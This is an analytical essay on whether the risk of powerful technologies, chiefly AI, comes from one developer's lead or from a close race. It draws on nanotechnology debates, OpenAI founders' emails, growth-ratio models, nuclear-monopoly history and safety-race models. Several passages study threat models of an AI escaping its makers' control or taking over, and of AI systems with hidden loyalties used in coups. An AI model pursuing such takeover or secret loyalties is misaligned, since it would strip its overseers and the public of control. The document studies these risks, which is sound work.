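# Does the danger from a new technology depend on one developer's lead or on how many people work on it?

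## The claim, its origins and the quantities it compares

Some technologies can do enormous harm by accident or in the wrong hands, and several groups usually work on them at once. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence (AI) are the standard examples. People disagree about which division of the work is most dangerous. Some fear a single group that pulls far ahead of the rest. Others fear a close race, in which each group cuts corners to avoid losing. Still others hold that every additional laboratory adds its own chance of disaster, regardless of how close the race is.

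The strongest form of the case against a runaway leader is that a thousand researchers at the same level are less dangerous than one group far ahead. If one of the thousand misuses his tools, the other 999 can respond with tools just as good. But if one group has technology that nobody else can match, nobody can stop that group, or repair the damage if its technology gets out of control. On this view, the number of people in the field hardly matters as long as none of them gets far ahead of the others.

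The claim combines two propositions, that a large lead is dangerous and that the number of researchers is close to irrelevant. A person can accept the first without the second. The thousand are also both more numerous and more equal than the lone group, so even if everyone agreed that the thousand were safer, we would not know whether their number or their equality made them so.

### Four quantities that the debate confuses

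The total number of researchers is the simplest quantity to state. It counts everyone who works on the technology, whoever employs them.

The number of independent developers is different from the number of people working on a technology. A developer here is a company, laboratory or state that builds the technology and decides for itself how fast and how carefully to proceed. Five hundred researchers under one director count as one developer, because one decision can halt all their work. Fragmentation is the division of an industry or research effort among more independent developers, and it can happen without anyone new entering the field.

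The lead, or gap, is how far the first developer is ahead of the second, measured in months or in capability. The first developer's position is the frontier, the highest capability any developer has reached.

Last comes the number of people who can use the finished technology. A state may keep a weapon to a handful of officers. An AI company may sell its system to hundreds of millions of customers and still keep the underlying model to itself, or it may release open weights, which means publishing a trained model's parameters so that anyone with enough computing power can run and alter it. (Whether to allow that is a live dispute, in which, as Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* relates, one side points to criminals and the other to self-defence.)

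A field of 10,000 researchers shows how far these quantities can move apart.

| | One big team, 18 months ahead | Ten teams, weeks apart | Ten teams, one of them 18 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | about 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Independent developers | one, plus a few small followers | ten | ten |
| Gap between first and second | 18 months | weeks | 18 months |
| People who can use the result | from a few to everyone | from a few to everyone | from a few to everyone |

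Judged by headcount alone, these three worlds are equally dangerous. If we look only at the gap, the one big team belongs with the lopsided ten, even though a safety rule would need the consent of one director in the first case and ten in the second. None of the three arrangements determines who gets to use the product. The big team might sell to the public, while the ten rivals might all be secret military programmes.

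In practice, the quantities affect each other. When a developer publishes all its work, that one decision adds users, lets some of them become developers, and shortens the developer's own lead. This is a large part of why arguments about openness are so hard to follow.

### Four harms

"Danger" can mean accident, misuse, war or domination. An accident is damage that nobody intended. For AI, this includes loss of control, in which developers cannot stop a system from pursuing goals they did not mean to give it. Misuse is the use of a working technology to hurt people. War includes fighting with the technology and fighting over it, for instance a strike to keep a rival from finishing the technology. Domination is rule by the leader over everyone else. It requires a decisive strategic advantage, which is a superiority large enough for its holder to dominate all others if it chooses.

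Domination depends almost by definition on the gap between the leading developer and its rivals, while misuse depends mostly on how many people have the technology. Accidents are harder to place because both the number of developers and the gap should matter. Each developer runs its own risks, but a developer whose rival is weeks behind is also in a race, a contest in which arriving first brings a reward and being careful takes time. A leader with time to spare can practice pacing, the deliberate slowing of capability work so that safety work can catch up. The older literature disagrees most sharply about war.

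The hazard is the chance of a disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. When a developer adds to the hazard, much of the harm would fall on outsiders, and economists would call the part the developer therefore ignores a hazard externality. The unilateralist's curse is that the more actors can each take a harmful step alone, the more likely it is that one of them misjudges and takes it. Ten laboratories that all rely on the same flawed safety test do not give the world ten separate chances of getting it right. If the flaw makes them all fail together, engineers call this a common-cause failure.

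### The nanotechnology debate

The fear of a single leader is as old as the atomic bomb, but its modern form owes a good deal to nanotechnology, particularly the "assembler" that Eric Drexler, an American engineer, described in *Engines of Creation* (1986). This machine, which nobody has built, would make products molecule by molecule, including more assemblers. In chapter 11, Drexler argued that the first state to have assemblers could multiply its factories, and then its weapons, so fast that it would have a decisive force before others could respond. The lead is dangerous in this argument because assemblers can copy themselves. A year's lead gives an ordinary arms manufacturer somewhat better weapons, but it might give the owner of a factory that builds factories vastly more of them.

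Five years later Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit turned the worry into a story in *Unbounding the Future*, a popular book that the Foresight Institute keeps online. In their scenario an isolated Japan builds the first molecular manipulator in a government-funded laboratory, without foreign researchers, and keeps its methods secret. The secrecy gives Japan only a short lead. A French laboratory soon succeeds with a somewhat different design, and the United States follows a year later with Department of Defense funding. Although no great power is especially hostile to any other, strategists on all sides run war games and find more and more ways for a technologically superior power to strike first in safety, while defences look possible "in principle, but not in time". The story breaks off in an arms race among several powers "with the quiet goal of preemptive use".

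It is only a story with chosen premises, but it connects the fear of a commanding lead with the fear of a close contest, which people tend to treat as rival concerns. Nobody in the story has a commanding lead. The contest is dangerous because such a lead would be so valuable, and because each power is close enough to hope for one and to fear that another will get it.

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, went further and put the danger squarely among equals. Nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate, he argued in the late 1990s in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, but self-replicating factories, or arms production fully automated by advanced AI, would make a confrontation "between rough equals" unstable. His mechanism has several steps:

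- Once arsenals can double quickly and cheaply, any state that holds back is restraining itself artificially, and it knows that its rivals may not.
- Each side therefore feels pressure to begin a full-scale build-up before the other does.
- As forces grow and come into close contact at sea and in space, the advantage goes to whoever strikes first.
- New and untested weapons meanwhile undermine confidence in the older deterrents, and the time for warning and decision shrinks.

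Gubrud also wrote that a country wholly at the mercy of a stronger power may seek an accommodation, while threats between well-matched sides generally harden attitudes, even when war would ruin both. This is nearly the opposite of the claim about a thousand equals.

Gubrud doubted that any state would gain a decisive lead. The cost of getting the technology early rises steeply, so a state might spend a fortune to gain only a few years on countries that could not afford a crash programme. It would have those years to impose a world order that kept competitors down, but it would face working nuclear arsenals, and democratic politicians would probably lack the nerve for an unprovoked attack. Gubrud's remedy was an integrated international security system, which amounts to reducing the number of independent military decision-makers. He acknowledged that his evidence, the Cold War, was mixed.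 The nuclear rivals avoided open combat and eventually sought détente, but the crisis of 1962 showed how they might have blundered into catastrophe. The argument that the next technology would be less stable than the bomb therefore rests on the assumed properties of machines that did not exist.

By the mid-2000s some people in the field wanted to avoid both a race and a monopoly. Treder (2006), in *Irresponsible Nanotechnology*, explained what the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group, meant by its name. Its first aim was to forestall a new arms race, and its second was to prevent a monopoly by one nation, one bloc of nations or one multinational corporation. Both aims are reasonable, but they are in tension because the surest way to avoid a race is to have only one developer, while the obvious way to end a monopoly is to add a competitor. Some form of shared control might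 satisfy both aims, but Treder's short list doesn't say how to establish it.

### OpenAI's founding argument

The same problem arose with AI in 2015, the year OpenAI was founded with a billion dollars in pledges. That May, Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to the entrepreneur Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that "someone other than Google" had better do it first. A month later he described a project for individual empowerment, "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the two messages from court records. Both predate the company, and they contain two different plans, one to beat the likely leader and the other to have no leader.

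Both plans appeared in the public announcement of 11 December 2015. In *Introducing OpenAI*, OpenAI (2015) wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It also thought it important to have "a leading research institution" that could put a good outcome for all above its own interest, and hoped to become that institution. A surviving copy of the announcement, *OpenAI Announced* (Brockman and Sutskever, 2015), instead reads "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same phrase the next day. OpenAI's page no longer includes the word "safely".

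Musk and Altman explained their reasoning more fully in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Scott Alexander quoted their answers in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. Musk thought that many AIs were probably better than a few. Levy asked whether open technology would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that "many, many AIs" would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He feared a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or fell to Dr. Evil.

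Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, came even closer to the claim about a thousand equals. In an interview with Fan (2015), in *Inside OpenAI*, he worried about a big for-profit company having "a huge lead, or even a monopoly", mainly because of its incentives. He thought it safer to have more AI experts with a shared awareness of the work. He also took some comfort from the field's history, which he saw as fast but incremental, without sudden "eureka" breakthroughs. This matters for the argument because followers have a chance to keep up when a field advances in small, visible steps.

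Altman's analogy with human society depends on three assumptions. First, owners must be able to control their AIs. Second, defence must be roughly as easy as attack, because 999 well-meaning users can do little against a weapon that works before they can respond. Third, equal access to the technology must give users roughly equal power, which is doubtful when some own far more computers than others.

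### The objection that openness arms the reckless

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander disputed the assumption about control by replacing Dr. Evil with two other characters. Dr. Good will test an AI until confident that it is safe, while Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race, and the best hope is that Dr. Good has an advantage because the ablest researchers have joined that side. If Dr. Good works out the basic principles and publishes them but holds off on building anything dangerous, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and run them. Open publication in effect lets the most careless person in the world decide when a dangerous AI gets built.

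So Alexander was arguing for a large gap, provided that the right developer holds it. He conceded that if AI advances slowly past the human level and stays easy to control, the main worry is who controls it, and OpenAI's approach makes the most sense. But if there is a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump from modest ability to far beyond human ability, and control is difficult, distributing AI to everyone achieves nothing, because soon nobody will be in charge of any of it. He thought a company taking over the world would be bad, but not on the same scale as human extinction.

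The two sides disagree most about how to rank the dangers. Altman was mostly talking about misuse and domination, Alexander about accidents. Each had a good answer to the harm he had in mind and a weaker one to the other's. Alexander's essay also reveals another weakness in his case. He had the impression, from people in the field, that various Dr. Amorals were already leading the competing teams. If the leading team is careless, secrecy does little except protect its lead. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a separate critique, adds that the race itself increases the danger, because making a powerful AI safe is probably harder than making it powerful, so anything that hurries a team makes a safe outcome less likely.

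OpenAI's founders had not planned to release everything. Three weeks before the launch, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, according to an email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024). Karpathy told Fan that the company was not obliged to share everything and that its name was in that respect a misnomer.

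Alexander's essay soon reached OpenAI's founders. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk a link to it and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, restated the objection accurately for his colleagues, including the unscrupulous actor with an overwhelming amount of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become "less open" as it got closer to building AI. He took "open" to mean that everyone should benefit from the result, and thought it was fine to keep the science private. Musk answered "Yup". The exchange appears among the court documents in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), and OpenAI cited it in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024) to show that its mission had never required giving the most advanced systems away. Within a month of the launch, then, the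 founders had privately accepted that AI could benefit people widely without wide access to the science.

OpenAI's founders still feared a single winner, but their remedy was changing. In a 2016 email quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*, Musk wrote that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In a July 2017 email included in OpenAI's account of the for-profit dispute, Sutskever told Musk and Greg Brockman, another founder, that OpenAI should "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought exclusive access to one promising chip design would put OpenAI far ahead of the competition. Two months later, he and Brockman told Musk that the goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable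 as people across most intellectual work. They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create such a dictatorship, and they objected to a company structure that would let Musk create one himself.

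## How a lead becomes the power to dominate others

A developer's lead in time gives it power over others only if three things happen. The lead has to produce a large difference in capability. That capability has to be enough to defeat rivals without unacceptable losses to the leader, even if some of the rivals have nuclear weapons. And somebody has to decide to use it. OpenAI's founders took it for granted that a developer who reached AGI early could end up ruling those who reached it late.

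The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined most of this chain in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that a developer that uses a decisive strategic advantage to suppress all competitors creates a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a tyranny, but it could also be a democracy or a set of global rules with effective enforcement.

### From months to a ratio

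Suppose that capability doubles every d months, and that the second developer follows exactly the same path as the first, L months later. If both start from a capability of C, then after t months the leader has C × 2^(t/d) and the follower has C × 2^((t − L)/d). Dividing one by the other gives

leader ÷ follower = 2^(L/d)

As long as both developers keep growing at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stays constant whatever the elapsed time t, and depends only on how many doublings fit into the lead.

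| Capability doubles every | 1-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.03 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 months | 1.06 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 4 months | 1.2 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

If a technology's capability doubles every year, a developer with a six-month lead has a system about 1.4 times as capable as its rivals' systems, which is roughly the advantage of a company with a better product. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the system 64 times as capable.

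The formula applies only to a capability that can be measured in units, such as factories or hours of research by an AI workforce. One candidate is effective computing power, which is the computing power used to train an AI model, adjusted for better methods. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, estimated that the best models were improving as if this quantity grew more than thirtyfold a year. At thirtyfold, a developer with a six-month lead would have about 5.5 times as much effective computing power as its rival, but nobody knows how much advantage that would give in a war.

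Growth may also speed up, and then the ratio no longer stays constant. In Bostrom's model, the rate at which an AI improves equals the effort and skill applied to improving it, divided by the difficulty of further improvement. People supply most of the effort until a point he calls the crossover, when the AI begins to supply more than everyone else combined. In one version of the model, the AI's capability doubles every 18 months on human effort alone. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and about 18 months after the crossover the AI is a thousand times more capable.

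If we run the same equations for two projects one month apart, the leader is only about 4 per cent ahead when it reaches the crossover. By the time the leader has grown a thousandfold, the follower has grown about 25-fold, so the ratio between them is roughly 40 to 1, although the lead is still one month. Bostrom offered the model only as an illustration, since improvement must get harder as a system approaches physical limits. When the leader hits those limits, the follower needs one more month to catch up. The advantage could therefore be enormous but very brief, and a leader who wanted to keep it would have to act against the follower while it lasted.

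### How long leads have lasted

To get an idea of how long a lead might realistically be, Bostrom listed when the United States and the Soviet Union each developed six technologies they competed over. The lags between them are very approximate.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
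| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

(The 36 months for the fusion bomb fit the Soviet two-stage weapon of November 1955. The 1953 test was of a weaker design.)

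Bostrom concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important projects. The six cases are all contests between the same two states, which both spent heavily and spied on each other, so a developer with poorer or less attentive rivals might stay ahead for longer. Three of the lags were four months or less and the other three were at least three years, a split that an average would hide.

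Most of these projects needed large amounts of new hardware. Mathematical ideas may be a closer parallel to AI, and Bostrom gives the example of cryptography. Academics discovered two of the central methods for exchanging secret messages in 1976 and 1978, but cryptographers at Britain's communications security group had known both since the early 1970s. They kept a lead of several years without obvious difficulty, because their work didn't require a factory that outsiders could spot.

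MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI able to do research could bring a century of progress in a decade. At ten times the usual speed, a lead of five months would contain as much progress as the four years in which only the United States had the bomb. But the formula depends only on the lead divided by the doubling time, L/d. If rivals also learn to copy ten times as fast, both shrink tenfold and the ratio doesn't change. Their paper gives some reason to think that copying would speed up somewhat less than research, because human learning and institutional schedules are hard to accelerate, although stealing a computer file is already quick.

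### Yudkowsky and Hanson on a sudden local lead

The best-known argument over whether one small project could outrun the world took place on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, thought it could. Robin Hanson, an economist, thought it very unlikely. They met for a live debate in 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a reference page named after the book of their exchange. ("Foom" is their word for a sudden explosion in ability.)

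Yudkowsky conceded that people had used computers to build better computers for decades, yet no person, company or country had compounded that advantage into control of the world. He thought this was because they depended on others. Someone with brilliant software still buys chips from one company and electricity from another, and cannot speed up either. But the owner of a nanotechnology factory that made its own parts and collected its own energy could reinvest every gain without waiting for anyone.

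He applied the idea to a hundred groups racing to build self-replicating machines, one of which succeeds a week before the rest. He argued that a week might not be enough, even though some such machines could spread across the Earth in two days on an estimate he cited. The winner would still need weapons or some other means of governing, and designing those takes time. Self-replication also comes in degrees. When one country's machines can make all of their own parts, another's may already make 90 per cent of theirs, and that country would still have its nuclear missiles.

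Research that speeds up research worried Yudkowsky more. In another of his examples, one state is a day ahead of the others in running copies of human researchers on computers, at ten thousand times human speed. In each hour of that lead, the copies do more than a year of work. If they spend the first hour making themselves ten times faster, they do over a decade of work in the next. He did not expect this future, because he thought someone would build a dangerous AI first. He expected wider gaps with AI, because single insights matter more and rival systems would be too different to use one another's improvements.

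Hanson thought this kind of story greatly overstated what a small team could do. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his description of the scenario he rejects, in which a team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in software architecture and applies it to its AI. Hanson replied that most progress comes from many small improvements by people in different places, who sell them, publish them or fail to keep them secret, so a team with one excellent idea still needs all the others. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), he wrote that in nine years of working in AI he had never seen a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices, and that getting a lot of detail right mattered far more.

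So Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how the gains from innovation are distributed. A developer can pull away by finding one idea if a handful of ideas produce most of the gains, but not if the gains are spread across thousands. More of the historical evidence supported Hanson. But his experience in AI had ended some twenty years before he wrote that passage, when AI systems did hardly any AI research, and Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens once they do most of it.

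In a guest contribution to Grace's post, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He added in the discussion below the post that a thousandfold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. By the same arithmetic, a larger team would need a smaller gain, about a hundredfold for a developer with a hundred billion dollars.

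One commenter objected that a project doesn't need to match the whole economy if it can defeat the armed forces, or if it can steal faster than others produce. Christiano thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to rob the world and go unpunished. But he allowed that if AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could find itself with 90 per cent of them. He considered this unlikely, and even less likely if people saw it coming.

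### Dominance without a sudden jump

Many people who side with Hanson infer that gradual progress rules out domination. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture of the future, "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", but disputed the inference. Even in that world, he put the chance that a single AI project would gain the ability to dominate at 30 per cent or more. One of his worries was that the leading project's AI might take over if its goals differed from those its makers intended. He was not predicting that a human group would take over.

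Imagining a faster industrial revolution shows why this is at least possible. Suppose that a 30-year technical advantage would have let one nineteenth-century power subdue all the others. If technology had advanced ten times faster, the same advantage would have taken three years to build up, and at a hundred times the speed, less than four months. Leads of that length are common in the table of superpower races. Diffusion is again the weak point of the argument, because the nineteenth-century powers sold one another machines and hired one another's engineers, and a 30-year gap between the leading ones was rare.

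A country might even come to dominate others without attacking anybody, a possibility Tom Davidson of Forethought examined in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025). If two economies both grow by 5 per cent a year, the larger one's share of their combined output stays the same. But if growth gets faster as an economy gets bigger, which is plausible once machines can build machines and do research, the larger economy's share rises. In a simple case, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size and one country starts out twice as large as another. The smaller economy has then only doubled by the time the larger one's output tends to infinity.

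Real output can't go to infinity, so the calculation shows only the direction of the effect. Land, minerals and energy would limit growth, and other countries own much of all three. Those countries could charge for these resources or demand access to the technology in return. A leader that traded freely would help the others grow too, so it would have to hoard its technology to outgrow them on anything like this scale.

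### Why a large lead may be of no use

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, has no discrete threshold. If the United States reached some such level a week before China, that alone would not make it dominant. Dominance depends on the gap in capabilities, which several ordinary processes keep narrowing.

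Leaks are the most familiar way for followers to close the gap. The Soviet bomb project benefited from extensive espionage inside the Manhattan Project, as Shulman and Armstrong point out in an early paper on AI arms races. Imitation doesn't always require spies, because rivals who hear that something works know that the effort is worthwhile. Bostrom compared followers to racing cyclists, who save effort by riding in the leader's slipstream but lose that shelter if they drop too far back. Similarly, a follower may be unable to use the leader's discoveries if its own technology is too primitive. Bostrom also thought that an AI project might leak less than a human one, since software has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach.

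Through trade, a leader willingly spreads its capability to others. Grace remarked that the lone inventor of writing would have been foolish to hoard it in a bid for power, even though writing might have looked well suited to one. Most technologies are worth more to their owners when many people use them. She added that AI systems could outdo all of humanity's combined work without anyone gaining an advantage, if the copies worked for different owners.

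Physical work also slows a leader down. Suppose a missile defence takes two years to design and three years to test and build. If an AI finishes the design in a day, the three years of testing and building remain, and much of that work is visible from space. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to speed up most in mathematics, computer science and other fields that don't need slow experiments. A leader with a 64-fold advantage in software could therefore have only a very modest advantage in weapons until it has machines that build machines.

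Nuclear deterrence is the hardest obstacle to turning a lead into dominance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, claimed in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. But several states already have nuclear weapons, and whoever held the lead could dominate them only by taking away their ability to retaliate. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale writes that this would involve finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, hitting them precisely, and stopping whatever survives. Pimpale argues that AI could make this feasible if it made large structures in space much cheaper and sped up military research.

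To disarm a nuclear-armed state, an attacker would need a nearly perfect strike. Suppose the state keeps ten missile submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. In the other 40 per cent of cases, at least one submarine survives with enough warheads to ruin the attacker's cities. Even if the chance for each submarine were 99 per cent, at least one would survive in nearly one case in ten. Having many times a rival's research capacity may therefore add little to a state's power to dominate that rival.

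Specialists disagree about whether AI could overcome this obstacle. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attacks and would be hard even for a superintelligence to overcome. Others fear that a superintelligence could find the submarines or build a missile shield without gaps. Shulman and Armstrong argue that a state only months behind could be many generations of technology behind, and that a gap this large is much more likely to allow a safe disarming strike than a gap of one generation. That seems right, but it assumes that the leader can build those generations of weapons in months as well as design them.

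The fear of a disarming strike can do harm even if nobody could carry one out. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that if superintelligence would be militarily decisive, a race for it makes war between great powers more likely, and a rival that is falling behind might try sabotage first.

### The decision, and who makes it

Bostrom gave several reasons why people with a decisive advantage might not use it. A state will not usually risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold expansion, because it values what it already has more than what it could gain. Conquest is also expensive. Leaders obey moral rules, and they may be unsure how an unprecedented and irreversible step would turn out.

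Conspirators also have to worry about one another. Bostrom pointed out that if 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power and shut out the rest, 35 of the 60 might then do the same to the other 25, so everyone in the group has a reason to uphold the existing rules. He thought few of these restraints would bind an AI acting for itself. It might want unlimited resources, it would have no colleagues to fear, and with a large enough advantage it could win with few losses. An AI that faithfully served one person would free that person from some of these restraints too.

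That last possibility is the subject of *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Anyone trying to seize a state has always needed other people, mainly soldiers to carry out orders and officials to keep the country running, and many attempts have failed because those people refused. With AI that can do their jobs, he or she would no longer need them. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey him alone. A developer's staff could build secret loyalties into systems that the army later adopts. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, break into computer networks and design weapons.

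A company one year ahead of its competitors may pose no threat to a foreign nuclear power but a serious one to its own government, which has no deterrent against a coup from within. Closing the gap between companies would help against a coup by the few people with exclusive access to the best AI systems, because others would have systems just as good. It would do little to stop a president whose obedient AI army came from five equally matched suppliers. To prevent that, the systems themselves must have safeguards, such as refusing to help anyone break the law, and outside inspectors must check them for hidden loyalties. No coup of this kind has happened, and the case for expecting one rests on how past coups worked and on what AI may soon be able to do.

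MacAskill and Moorhouse also list takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the dangers to prepare for. They recommend spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. These recommendations are close to the view that a thousand equals are safer than one leader, but they are meant to prevent domination and don't address accidents.

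### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The American nuclear monopoly is one good historical test of whether a lead becomes the power to dominate others. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and was the only country with the weapon until the Soviet Union tested its own 49 months later, on 29 August 1949. The United States did not conquer the world in that time, and whether it could have is less clear than it seems.

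The American nuclear arsenal was tiny at first. Working from declassified records, the historian David Alan Rosenberg counted 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. The bombs were huge, crews needed about two days to assemble each one by hand, and the air force had only a few dozen aircraft able to carry them. In 1949 the stockpile was well over a hundred, but the monopoly was nearly over. The United States had a complete lead in the technology while the Soviet Union had no bombs, but its usable advantage grew slowly and was greater just after the monopoly than during most of it.

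Some people did want the United States to use its lead in atomic weapons. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would not let any country outside a firm alliance make atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's capacity to make them in good time. Bostrom names the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann as prominent intellectuals who favoured launching or threatening a first strike, though Russell mainly hoped that the threat would be enough. Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, did not publicly call for a willingness to start a war to compel peace until August 1950, a year after the Soviet test, and the government disowned his speech.

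The United States also made a peaceful proposal, the Baruch plan of 1946. It would have given up its nuclear monopoly to an international agency in charge of uranium mining and nuclear technology everywhere. The permanent members of the United Nations Security Council would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that no great power could block its own punishment. Stalin rejected the plan because he could see that his side would be outvoted.

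Several of the obstacles already described help explain why the United States did not start a preventive war. A few dozen bombs would have killed enormous numbers of people but might not have defeated the Soviet Union, which had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, as a reader of Grace's summary pointed out. The Red Army could have responded by invading western Europe. Americans had just finished one world war, and many would have found an unprovoked attack on a recent ally monstrous. The government also thought it had more time, and a leader that overestimates its lead can miss the chance to attack without ever deciding to. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

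The US monopoly on atomic weapons wasn't even much use for threats. Stalin blockaded the western sectors of Berlin in June 1948, during the monopoly, and the United States answered with an airlift.

The United States had a complete technical lead in nuclear weapons for four years, and this did not produce domination, which counts against any claim that a lead is enough by itself. The case is weaker evidence that leaders show restraint, because we cannot tell how much of the restraint came from principle and how much from a shortage of bombs. A different government with the same arsenal might have acted differently. Nobody knows, for example, what Stalin's government would have done with the monopoly.

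It is weaker still as a guide to AI, because using an advantage in AI could take far less money and far fewer lives. World conquest by atomic bombing would have taken an almost unthinkable toll even in 1948. Bostrom asked readers to imagine a country so far ahead that it could disarm every other country at the press of a button without hurting anyone, which he thought would be much more tempting. Shulman and Armstrong argue that if AI sped up progress enough, gaps like those between the first nuclear powers would let the leader make its monopoly permanent with far less spending and loss of life than the United States would have faced.

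## How the gap to the second developer sets the leader's care

A long lead makes domination easier, but it also gives the leader time to be careful. A developer whose nearest rival is a year behind can spend six months testing its system and still finish first. If the rival is two weeks behind, the same six months would let the rival finish first. A longer lead may therefore make an accident less likely, and people who worry mainly about accidents often want the leader to be well ahead.

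Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, took roughly this position in an interview with ChinaTalk. The interviewer asked how he had come to support American limits on selling advanced chips to China after years of warnings about racing. Amodei answered that the limits and the warnings were not really opposed. He still worried about a race, specifically one in which the United States and China were equally matched.

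Estimates of how much time a lead would have to provide are guesses. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans for keeping AI under control by how much time each would leave for safety work. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years, and a lead secured by the US government one to three. A leading company acting alone would have only its own lead of two to nine months, which it would spend preparing a rapid and possibly "janky" handover to AI systems. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a plan for a company 1 to 12 months ahead but states that the plan does not ensure a high degree of safety.

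A lead also gives the leader time to react. Suppose two states agree to slow down, and the one behind secretly speeds up. It has to close the gap before it can get ahead, and in the meantime the leader can find out and respond. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower closes the gap faster if it relies little on knowledge that spreads from others.

### A race in which caution costs speed

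Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the idea into a small mathematical model, which several later researchers have extended. In the model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

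If the winner's system works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. Let Δ be the gap in capability between the best team and the second, and let the leader choose safety s. To overtake the leader, the second team must make up the gap by taking fewer precautions, so its own safety has to be just below s − Δ. That is also the most it can expect from winning, because a victory is worth something only if the system works. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − e)s. The second team therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

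s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without losing, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e)

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, with only a brief explanation. The derivation takes its payoffs from *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, in which Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) wrote them out while extending the model. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) recovered the formula as a special case of a more general model and worked out that the second team's safety is 1 − e times the leader's.

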